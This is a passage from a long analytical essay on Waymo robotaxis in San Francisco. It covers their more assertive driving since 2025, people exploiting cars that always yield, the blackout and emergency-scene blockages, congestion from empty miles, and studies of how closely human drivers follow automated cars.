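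Some drivers liked the change too. A contributor to the forum thread who drives daily on the west side of San Francisco called the cars "not aggressive but assertive" and still preferred sharing the road with them to sharing it with humans. Sophia Yen followed two Waymos through a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes and watched both change lanes at the same time. She compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver.

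The older faults remain. When Axios asked readers for stories in May 2026, one described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles and caused traffic jams (*What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, 2026). An update that makes a car quicker at a four-way stop may not help it deal with something it doesn't recognise.

### What people on foot lose

Pedestrians had come to rely on a Waymo staying still until they were well clear, and some miss that. Marc Schreiber, who was surprised at a crosswalk by an accelerating Waymo, told Bindley that he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly.

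The added physical risk is small if the car starts gently. Suppose a pedestrian clears the car's path, then turns back for a dropped glove one second after the car starts moving. At the gentle acceleration used above, the car has travelled less than a metre and is doing about 5 km/h, so it can stop almost at once. But the pedestrian can no longer count on the car staying put and has to keep track of it, which is harder for a blind person or for a parent whose child may run back.

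At the end of August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a street in Noe Valley when his two-year-old daughter fell in the crosswalk, just as a Waymo moved off from its stop sign. He pushed her stroller between her and the car, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Fisher believes his daughter could have been killed. Waymo says the car had detected them both and had already stopped before he moved the stroller. Even if Waymo is right, Fisher had about a second to decide whether to trust a car that had just started towards his child. Four metres would count as a normal clearance on Liu and colleagues' scale.

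Complaints about Waymos at crosswalks began before the 2025 change, so they are harder to blame on it. In December 2024 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that more than a dozen Waymos had failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in one week (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person means to cross, such as forward motion, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't yield (Slashdot, *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*). Fowler countered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

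### Where assertive driving becomes rule-breaking

In September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologised over the car's speaker. The officers couldn't write a ticket, because California law then let them cite only a human driver for a moving violation. Newsday (2025) reported that their citation books had no box for a robot driver. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets the police cite the company, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025).

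The U-turn is weak evidence that Waymo had loosened its rules on purpose. The police called it a glitch, and software that missed the sign would have made the same turn in 2023. Other reports describe driving that looks more impatient. Bindley describes a Waymo in Pacific Heights that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a camera caught another Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars on the I-280 freeway.

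Because the cars share their software, a single error can affect many of them. In *Robotaxi hooligans*, an article for the insurance trade, Sellers warns that a faulty update meant to make the cars less hesitant could cause a cluster of similar collisions across a city within a short time. Sellers adds that insurers will find it harder to assign blame when a car takes a gap in traffic that a human might not have taken.

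Waymo points to its safety record. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were still in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers through the end of 2025, although that total includes miles from both before and after the change. According to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), the company told CNN that the collected incidents were a tiny fraction of millions of rides.

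Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual cases. He said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but the rules sometimes conflict, so the software has to make common-sense trade-offs. This reasonably explains the delivery truck case, where any choice breaks a rule, but not a lane change without a signal or a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it. In both of those cases, the car could have obeyed the law by taking a few more seconds.

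## The case that people will take advantage of a car that always yields

People who learn that a Waymo always gives way may stop giving way to it. When two cars reach a narrow gap together, each driver holds back partly because the other might not stop. A driver who is sure the other car will brake has less reason to wait. If people do stop giving way, the delays a passive Waymo causes will grow as the people around it get used to it.

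### Millard-Ball's prediction

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He compared crossing in front of a car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

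People can step in front of an automated car expecting it to stop, because it is neither drunk nor distracted and its software makes it yield. A human driver can win at chicken by seeming willing to crash, but an automated car can't. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, his 2016 summary for city planners, Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050 because people cross wherever they like. He wrote that, for the car's passengers, the trip would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

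Most of Millard-Ball's examples involve pedestrians, but he also expected cyclists to ride in front of automated cars, and automated cars to cut in front of each other. The same reasoning applies to a human driver who turns left across a Waymo's path or takes the Waymo's turn at a four-way stop. His argument was a prediction rather than a finding. He told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he wanted to step in front of an automated car himself but always saw them "a bit too late".

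The prediction depends on the car having room to brake and on people being able to recognise it as automated. Stepping out just in front of one would still be foolish. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball thought pedestrians might keep waiting during the early years because they couldn't tell which cars had a human driver. San Franciscans can already tell, because Waymos are easy to recognise.

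### When it pays to go

Suppose a driver wants to turn left in front of an oncoming car. Going at once gains T if the other car yields, which it does with probability p. If it doesn't yield, going costs C on average. Waiting counts as zero, so:

value of going = pT − (1 − p)C

This is positive, and going pays, when:

p > C ÷ (T + C)

With T = 1 and C = 1,000, going benefits the driver on average only if the other car yields more than 99.9% of the time. Going is worth about −9 (0.99 − 10) against a human who yields 99% of the time, and about +0.9 (0.9999 − 0.1) against a car that yields 99.99% of the time. The two yielding rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the second car fails to yield only a hundredth as often, which makes going the better choice.

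The result depends heavily on C. If the turn saves ten seconds and the driver values time at $36 an hour, T is worth ten cents and a C of 1,000 equals only $100. The table uses the same value of T with higher costs.

| Average cost if the other car doesn't yield | Yielding rate above which going pays | Value of going against a 99% yielder | Value against a 99.99% yielder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 99.9% | −$0.90 | +$0.09 |
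| $2,000 | 99.995% | −$20 | −$0.10 |
| $100,000 | 99.9999% | −$1,000 | −$10 |

In slow traffic the first row may be realistic. If the other driver fails to yield, there usually isn't a crash, because the driver who went ahead can still brake or swerve. If one failure in 20 led to a $2,000 repair, the average cost per failure would be $100. For someone who steps in front of a fast car, the third row is closer, and even a 99.99% yielding rate is too low. The argument therefore seems stronger for drivers competing for space at low speed than for the pedestrians Millard-Ball mostly wrote about.

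Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, found a threshold of 99.8% using similar payoffs. Their threshold is lower mainly because they counted waiting as a loss rather than zero. They warned that such a model is too narrow because it leaves out traffic law and social norms. The model also assumes that people know how often the other car yields, which a driver new to Waymos can only guess.

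### Exploiting a Waymo or learning how it drives

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found that drivers typically left about two metres less room when cutting in front of a Waymo than in front of a human-driven vehicle, and offered two explanations. One is purposeful exploitation, in which drivers take a gap they wouldn't take in front of an attentive human because they know the Waymo won't speed up to close it. The other is implicit recalibration, in which drivers come to accept a smaller gap, perhaps without noticing, because they have correctly learned that the Waymo's smooth, reliable braking lowers the risk.

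Adding one more cost to the formula shows the difference. Drivers who push in front of somebody may feel guilty, or get an angry look or a blast of the horn. Call this cost G:

value of going = pT − (1 − p)C − G

Recalibration raises p, the driver's estimate of how reliably the other car yields. Exploitation comes from a lower G, because the driver minds inconveniencing a machine less than inconveniencing a person. Suppose the other car has a human driver who is certain to brake, so p = 1 and there is no crash risk. With T = 1 and G = 2, a considerate person still waits, but the same person goes in front of a Waymo if G falls to zero.

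A driver who has only recalibrated their expectations should still let a Waymo merge when it signals, as they would an equally careful human driver, but a driver who exploits the car won't. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare how people treat a human and a machine when they expect both to cooperate.

### How people treat cooperative machines in the laboratory

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, made that comparison in nine online experiments. In their Trust game, the first player could stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The second player already knew that the first had cooperated, so there was no risk to misjudge.

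When the first player was human, 75% of second players shared the gains, compared with 34% when it was an AI. The second players had not expected the AI to be less cooperative: 83% predicted that it would trust them, and 79% predicted that a human would. In another game, designed to test kindness, 43% of players returned a favour to a human and 22% to an AI. Those who exploited the AI also felt much less guilty about it, which is consistent with a lower G.

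The researchers also had people play chicken. If both players gave way, each got 70 points. If only one did, that player got 20 and the other got 100, and if neither did, both got nothing. People gave way to a human 69% of the time and to an AI 56% of the time, although they expected both to give way about equally often. Given those expectations, purely selfish players would never have given way, because pushing on against an AI that gives way 70% of the time earns 70 points on average, while giving way earns 55. Yet more than half of the players gave way to the AI, and even more did when the researchers repeated the game with a different description of it.

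Other laboratory results are mostly similar. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, in which people became more selfish and tried to exploit the computers. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people's choices lowered payoffs in all five of its games when their partner was an AI.

People in Japan behaved differently, however. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game there with translated instructions. Second players cooperated with an AI 56% of the time and with a human 66% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same. Willingness to exploit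 machines therefore seems to depend on local attitudes, which could change as people get used to robotaxis.

Driving differs from these games. The players met a partner only once, played for a couple of dollars, and nobody could get hurt. The AI had no use for money, whereas a driver who cuts off a Waymo may delay a passenger. But Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, and a driver who sees that the car is empty may feel as free to exploit it as the players did.

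### Taking away the risk of a crash

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, came closer to real driving. They paired 300 people and had each pair steer small robotic cars over the internet towards each other along a single road. Players earned more the faster they reached the far end, up to $1.50 a round. To avoid a crash, one of them had to leave the road, which cut that car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so the players could take turns giving way.

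Without automation, one of the two players gave way in 34.6% of rounds, and they crashed in 10.7%. When the cars steered themselves out of head-on collisions, crashes became rarer, but one player gave way in only 4.7% of rounds. Nobody took turns, because a player who kept going straight had nothing to lose. Pairs who started with automatic steering still cooperated less after the researchers switched it off.

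Automatic braking had the opposite effect. The cars stopped once when they got close, but the players still had to decide who would go first, and one of them gave way in 48.6% of rounds. Removing the danger doesn't eliminate courtesy if people still have to resolve the conflict themselves. A Waymo that stops and waits for the other driver to go resolves it for them, so it may be more like the automatic steering. The comparison is imperfect because both players were human and had the same equipment.

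Şahin and colleagues had 36 people deliver pizzas across a busy virtual-reality street for points. Participants could either cross in a gap of about three seconds or wait for the traffic to pass. The automated cars always stopped for them, while the human-driven ones sometimes didn't. Participants crossed early in 71.4% of trials with an automated car and 57.4% with a human-driven one. But after comparing cases with equal risk, the researchers concluded that the difference came largely from the risk and not from the automation. This looks like people recalibrating to a lower risk. However, the human drivers were also simulated, so participants may have felt no more guilt about crossing in front of them than in front of the software.

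Pedestrians surveyed in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* said they would be more careful around automated cars than human-driven ones in all but one situation. People who have never encountered such a car may distrust it at first and test it only after seeing it stop many times.

### What drivers did in 7,636 lane changes

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) looked for this behaviour on real roads in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. They extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings that Waymo's cars made of themselves and the traffic around them. For each, they studied the car that changed lanes and the car behind it in the new lane.

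A clustering program sorted the cars into two groups by how they moved. The researchers called a lane-changer cooperative if it moved across slowly and smoothly without gaining much speed, and a car behind cooperative if it slowed down. Waymos were cooperative in 69.0% of their lane changes, compared with 57.9% for human drivers, and in 33.1% of cases as the car behind, compared with 26.1% for human drivers.

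In the study, humans changed lanes cooperatively 61% of the time when the car behind was a Waymo and 57% when it was driven by another human. When they were driving the car behind, they cooperated with a Waymo 32% of the time and with another human 25%. If people were exploiting Waymos, they should have cooperated with them less often than with other humans.

Chung and colleagues then estimated what each driver gained from each combination of choices, and checked which lane changes were social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, both drivers do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other or afraid that the other will. About 4% of lane changes were dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind. Chicken, the game behind Millard-Ball's prediction, was rare in either role. Only 26 of the 1,706 human lane changes in front of a Waymo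 were dilemmas that gave the human a reason to exploit a cooperative Waymo.

Finally, they simulated 400 vehicles that repeatedly played these lane changes against their neighbours. Each vehicle tended to copy neighbours of its own type, human or automated, that were doing better. Overall cooperation rose over time whether automated cars made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. Millard-Ball's argument suggests the opposite, that drivers would push in more as they met more cars that yield. However, human cooperation rose less when there were more automated cars, possibly because the simulated humans had fewer other humans to copy.

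The paper presents the study as a demonstration of a method and cautions against drawing conclusions from this dataset because it contains inaccuracies. The dataset also includes only completed lane changes, so it leaves out drivers who tried to move over and gave up when the car behind wouldn't let them in.

Their definition of cooperation also leaves out the size of the gap. A driver who moves gently into a tight space in front of a Waymo counts as cooperative, even if they chose the space because they knew the Waymo would brake. Cars behind counted as cooperative if they slowed. These cars lost 18 km/h on average, but a car approaching a red light would slow down too. The researchers also estimated the payoffs from drivers' behavior, so the payoffs aren't independent evidence of what drivers stood to gain.

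The recordings are also old. Waymo released the dataset in 2021, when its service was still small, so few of the drivers in it can have had much practice with its cars. Millard-Ball predicts what people will do once they have learned that a car will always stop. At most, the study shows that drivers didn't immediately take advantage of Waymos.

### What might hold people back

Waymos still share the road with many human drivers. Suppose someone wants to turn left across two lanes, with a Waymo in the nearer lane and a human driver in the farther one. If the Waymo yields 99.99% of the time and the human 99%, both yield about 98.99% of the time. With T = 1 and C = 1,000, turning is worth about −9, almost the same as if there were no Waymo. Taking advantage of the Waymo is worthwhile only when it is the only car in the way, as it often is when someone cuts in front of it or takes its turn at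 a stop sign.

Fines can also deter people from taking advantage. In the first row of the earlier table, going in front of the car that yields 99.99% of the time was worth nine cents. If doing so is illegal and the fine is $200, a 1-in-2,200 chance of being fined cancels that gain. In the virtual pizza game, people were less likely to cross early when a police officer was present, whatever type of car was coming. Millard-Ball suggested that cities might respond with fences along the pavement and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, though he also saw a chance to give pedestrians more of the street.

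A Waymo's cameras can capture the number plate of a car that cuts it off, which might help enforce the law. They are more likely to deter someone who deliberately blocks or damages the car than someone who squeezes in ahead of it, because forcing another car to slow a little isn't always an offence and the police are unlikely to pursue a driver over it. The cameras also don't make anyone let a Waymo merge, since refusing to make room is usually legal. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 games, warned in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars would cause traffic jams if nobody let them in.

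The most direct response is for the car to yield less often, which is one effect of the assertive style that Waymo adopted in 2025. If a Waymo takes its turn at a four-way stop, other drivers can't count on going first. But once a car or pedestrian is in its path, the Waymo has to brake, however assertive it is, and people can learn that too. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled two road users who can signal their intentions only by moving forward, and found that the best strategy for each includes a small chance of letting a collision happen. No robotaxi company could adopt that openly. Şahin and colleagues mention a milder proposal, in which the car intrudes on a pedestrian's personal space without any serious risk of hitting them.

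A car might not need a threat if people see it as fair. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds against AI agents they knew were machines. They cooperated with fair agents as much as they did with other humans, but cooperated less with agents that always cooperated. For a Waymo, acting fairly might mean taking its turn when it has the right of way and letting other drivers take theirs.

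## The case that crash rates leave out the cost to the city

A Waymo can hold up a bus, an ambulance or a whole street without crashing. City transport agencies, fire departments, safety advocates and some scholars argue that crash rates leave out these delays. In December 2025 a stopped Waymo held up a San Francisco transit vehicle for 41 minutes, in an incident not counted as a crash. If 40 people were aboard, they lost about 27 hours in total.

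Critics also worry about many cars failing at once. Waymo's cars run the same software and rely on the same support staff, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose 800 robotaxis each have a 1% chance of stalling in any given hour. If they stall independently, about eight stall each hour, and almost never more than 20. If instead a shared fault stops all 800 in one hour out of every 100, and none stall otherwise, the average is still eight an hour. But in that one hour, 800 cars block traffic at the same time.

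### Early stalls and a row of cones

San Francisco received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise in the second half of 2022, when it was the only company selling driverless rides there (Guzman, 2023, *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*). In June 2022, a Cruise car ran over a hose at an active fire. In January 2023, firefighters smashed the front window of another to keep it from doing the same. That month, a Waymo stopped in an intersection just before 9 a.m. and backed up traffic until staff moved it.

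Both companies told Guzman that their cars stop for safety. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars sometimes enter a "fail state" and pause when they can't tell which path is safest. A stopped car is unlikely to run anyone over, but it delays the people behind it. In 2023 the city gave WIRED dashcam footage of eight run-ins between transit vehicles and self-driving cars, according to Jalopnik's *Watch What Happens When A Self-Driving Car Clogs Up San Francisco Streets*.

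On 16 April 2024, six Waymos stopped at traffic cones on the way to a freeway on-ramp at Potrero Avenue. Human drivers got out and moved the cones to get past, according to Zhou (2025), *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. The software probably interpreted the cones as a road closure, which left the first car without a permitted path.

### Waymos facing other Waymos

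Yielding works only if the other driver then goes. Zhou describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos sit behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, has stopped partway past the van, and a fourth is stuck behind the third. In December 2025, two empty Waymos touched at low speed while one was turning around on a crowded dead-end street. They blocked a third Waymo, which blocked a man who had just driven out of his garage. Waymo's roadside staff had to drive the two cars away.

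Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when several meet. Two cars that follow the same rule in mirror-image positions will either both wait or both go and then brake. Adding chance would break the tie. If each car went with a probability of one half at every attempt, exactly one would go on half of the attempts, so the standoff would take two attempts to clear on average. Waymo runs both cars, so it could clear the standoff faster by telling one to go first.

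### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The delays came from an extra check that Waymo had added when its service was new. In some cases a car sent remote assistance a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo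 suspended rides at 5:55 p.m.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 12 normally arrive, so waits are short. If a blackout raises arrivals to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 57 cars in its fleet, according to a CNN investigation (June 2026). That may be enough on an ordinary day, when each car seldom needs help.

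The table combines Waymo's figures with those in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| 20 December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymos that drove in the blackout area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
| Stops that ended with someone retrieving the car | about 64 |
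| Incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 |
| Incidents reported to the city the Saturday before | 6 |
| Calls from 911 dispatchers to Waymo's hotline | 31 |

There were about 1,600 stops, or nearly two for each Waymo, though some accounts give that figure as the number of cars that froze. The official definition covers stops in which the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total also includes cars that were merely stuck in traffic. It says over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The city recorded 42 incidents, probably an undercount because staff were too busy to write everything down. Seven of the incidents involved Waymos blocking the city's buses or trams.

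Three of the blockages affected the fire department. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. An ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo near Natoma and 7th Streets and arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire in Chinatown, a Waymo blocked an additional unit on Grant Avenue, although the first crew had arrived within four minutes. A dispatcher trying to get that car moved was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Another staff member spent 53 minutes on one call to the hotline, mostly on hold.

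Waymo's lawyer told the CPUC in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, but the city had records of at least four such incidents.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is arguably level 3, not level 4, if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote assistance where a human driver wouldn't. His reason is that the car doesn't reach a safe stop by itself. He wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe enough stop. That seems right to me as a matter of definition, but a stricter label alone wouldn't keep stopped cars from blocking intersections.

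Smith also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each one separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in questions from its cars about dark signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so cars there ask less often. Both changes should help in another power cut, though they leave more of the decision to the car. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed that emergency crews shouldn't have to move its cars, according to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

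An earthquake would test the system much harder, because it could also cut phone networks and close roads. funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reposts part of a Reuters article in which Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "just a shot across the bow". He and another specialist, Missy Cummings, said operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

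### Emergency crews

CNN searched emergency calls, police reports and city council meeting records, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos seemed confused. A Waymo in Phoenix drove onto light rail tracks with a passenger inside, and one in Austin appeared to cross a double yellow line and drive on the wrong side of the road. Waymos also failed to stop for emergency vehicles or blocked their way, and emergency crews sometimes had to move the cars. Waymo replied that it safely completes more than half a million rides a week. CNN's count can't be used to calculate a rate because it includes only what people happened to report. Federal and state rules don't require Waymo to fully track near misses.

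In Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion, and a remote worker asked for an officer's identification before acting, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). Video in ABC News' *Waymo car disrupts first responders of deadly Dallas apartment complex fire* (2026) shows a constable pleading with Waymo's support staff to move the car. Asking for identification is a sensible precaution against strangers directing the car, but at a fire it takes time that a driver behind the wheel wouldn't need. Officials in Austin said Waymos also obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, SFist reported.

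Emergency crews also answer calls about passengers who won't wake up. A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger, but Waymo's staff can only talk through the speakers and then call 911. Austin had 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital, according to *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by TTNews. Smith told Bloomberg that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. Waymo says it has more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers.

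On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal road safety agency NHTSA, wrote to robotaxi developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and asked the companies to present solutions that month (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison didn't name a company, but Axios interpreted the letter as aimed at Waymo (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026).

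California had already written stricter rules, which took effect that July. According to AI Directory, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and officials can order their cars to leave an area within two minutes. The 30-second limit addresses the hotline delays during the blackout, but an order to leave will be hard to obey if the cars are already stuck.

### The Fourth of July

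More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreed to restrict where people could order cars. But the centre received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show. Several had run out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to them, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of the cars were stranded.

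Two Waymos also drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Koopman told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, so they don't request help. During the blackout, they had requested it too often. Waymo has to decide how uncertain a car must be before it requests help, and the two events suggest that no single threshold suits both.

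Waymo said several factors caused the jams and that its cars had "contributed to congestion". It also said the rate of unusual incidents was falling as the company grew. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to treating such a night as unusual, because large crowds are normal in a big city. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to set standards for how driverless cars operate during major events and emergencies.

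### Twenty-three Waymos on Brannan Street

In November 2026 a driver filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a box truck on Brannan Street in San Francisco. With two metres between cars, the line would have been about 150 metres long. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger (2026) infers from the video that the truck had apparently parked in the second lane and the Waymos wouldn't cross a double solid line to pass it. Waymo may have another explanation.

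Chris Ludwick had said eleven months earlier that Waymos now go around a truck in this position. If Herger is right, they don't always do so. One car waiting behind a truck causes a small delay, but 23 cars doing the same can fill a block. If 23 human drivers each had an independent one-in-five chance of pulling out, all of them would stay put less than 1% of the time. The cars further back may also have detected only an ordinary queue.

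### Empty cars, bike lanes and parking tickets

Robotaxis add to traffic even when they work perfectly. Waymo's California cars drive 47.9% of their miles without a rider, so they cover about 1.92 miles for every mile they carry someone. A person who takes a Waymo to work instead of driving nearly doubles the traffic from that trip, though the city needs one fewer parking space. Switching from Uber changes traffic little, since Uber's drivers also travel empty between fares, but switching from the bus adds all 1.92 miles for each mile ridden.

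The effect on a city depends on what people would have done without Waymo. In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*, Waymo policy manager Anthony Perez says the company wants to get people out of their own cars, but Waymo gave the outlet no proof that this is happening. San Francisco's congestion report attributes about half of the increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, and says it is reasonable to expect something similar from robotaxis. That forecast rests on an analogy, and nobody has yet measured Waymo's own share of congestion.

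David Zipper, a transport journalist, told Streetsblog NYC that enough extra driving could cancel out the benefit of safer cars. For crashes, that would take a lot of extra driving. If a robotaxi crashed a fifth as often per mile as a human driver, someone who switched from driving would still account for about 60% fewer crashes, even counting the empty miles. But an empty mile adds as much to congestion as a mile with a passenger.

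Waymos also take up space when they stop. Christopher White of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition said Waymo had told advocates that keeping out of bike lanes at pick-ups and drop-offs was "too high a bar", because customers expect to stop there. The company's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to Electrek (2026). Part of the rise must come from the larger fleet. The fines since January 2025 total $957,008, or about $115 each, which is little for a company of Waymo's size.

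### Human drivers block streets too

Human drivers double-park, break down and get in the way of fire engines every day. A human driver parked the truck on Brannan Street. During the blackout, 911 operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the city says the large majority of them had nothing to do with robotaxis. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran the SFMTA until the end of 2024 and often clashed with the robotaxi companies, told Zipper that Waymos had become better than he is at spotting hidden pedestrians.

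Critics' best answer is that a human driver can usually move within seconds when a firefighter shouts, and risks a fine or jail by refusing. With a Waymo, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and may end up driving it away themselves. The comparison is fair for a single car, and it is worse for Waymo when dozens need help at once.

Nobody seems to know whether Waymos block streets more often per mile than human drivers do. Researchers can use police reports to estimate how often people crash, but cities keep no similar record of how often they block a lane for a few minutes. The SFMTA asked the CPUC to publish the number, length and location of Waymo's stops, so that the city could at least plan around them. Waymo voluntarily released its totals for the blackout, but maintained that such data are confidential.

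## Do human drivers leave less room around a Waymo?

If drivers have learned that a Waymo always makes room for them, they should leave less space around it. Researchers have measured how closely drivers follow automated cars and how much space they leave when merging in front of one, and most found somewhat shorter distances. But few of these studies involved Waymos, and those that did used recordings from years before the company made its cars more assertive.

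### Field experiments

Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues ran one of the first experiments, reported in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2019). A volunteer drove last in a line of three vehicles, and the researchers compared how the volunteer followed Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt and a car with a human driver. The scenarios were based on recordings of traffic on the US-101 freeway in California. The nine volunteers kept shorter headways behind the Bolt and drove more smoothly, according to a summary in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). Alhuraish and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that speeds became more variable. That is probably a mistake, because Chung and colleagues describe a later analysis of the data that found drivers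 were more consistent behind the Bolt.

A steady car is easier to follow closely than one that keeps speeding up and slowing down, so the volunteers may have been reacting to how the Bolt moved and not to the fact that it drove itself. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in China (*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, 2020) by making the automated car recognisable in some runs and making it look like any other car in others. Ten drivers made 14 runs each, some at steady speeds between 10 and 60 km/h and some at changing speeds.

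The drivers treated the automated car differently only when they could recognise it, and their reaction depended on what they thought of the technology. Those who believed in automated cars followed more closely, sceptics left more room, and the rest drove as usual. The study had only ten drivers, so each group was very small. San Franciscans can recognise a Waymo, so the distance they leave could shrink or grow as opinions change, even if the cars drive as before.

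In a study by Mahdinia and colleagues (2021), nine American drivers followed a car that used either a human driver's speed pattern or its own automated one. They kept slightly shorter headways when the car used its automated pattern, and their speed varied less. According to Chung and colleagues, the results pointed to more stable traffic, less fuel use and a lower crash risk. A slightly shorter headway behind a car that drives more smoothly needn't be more dangerous.

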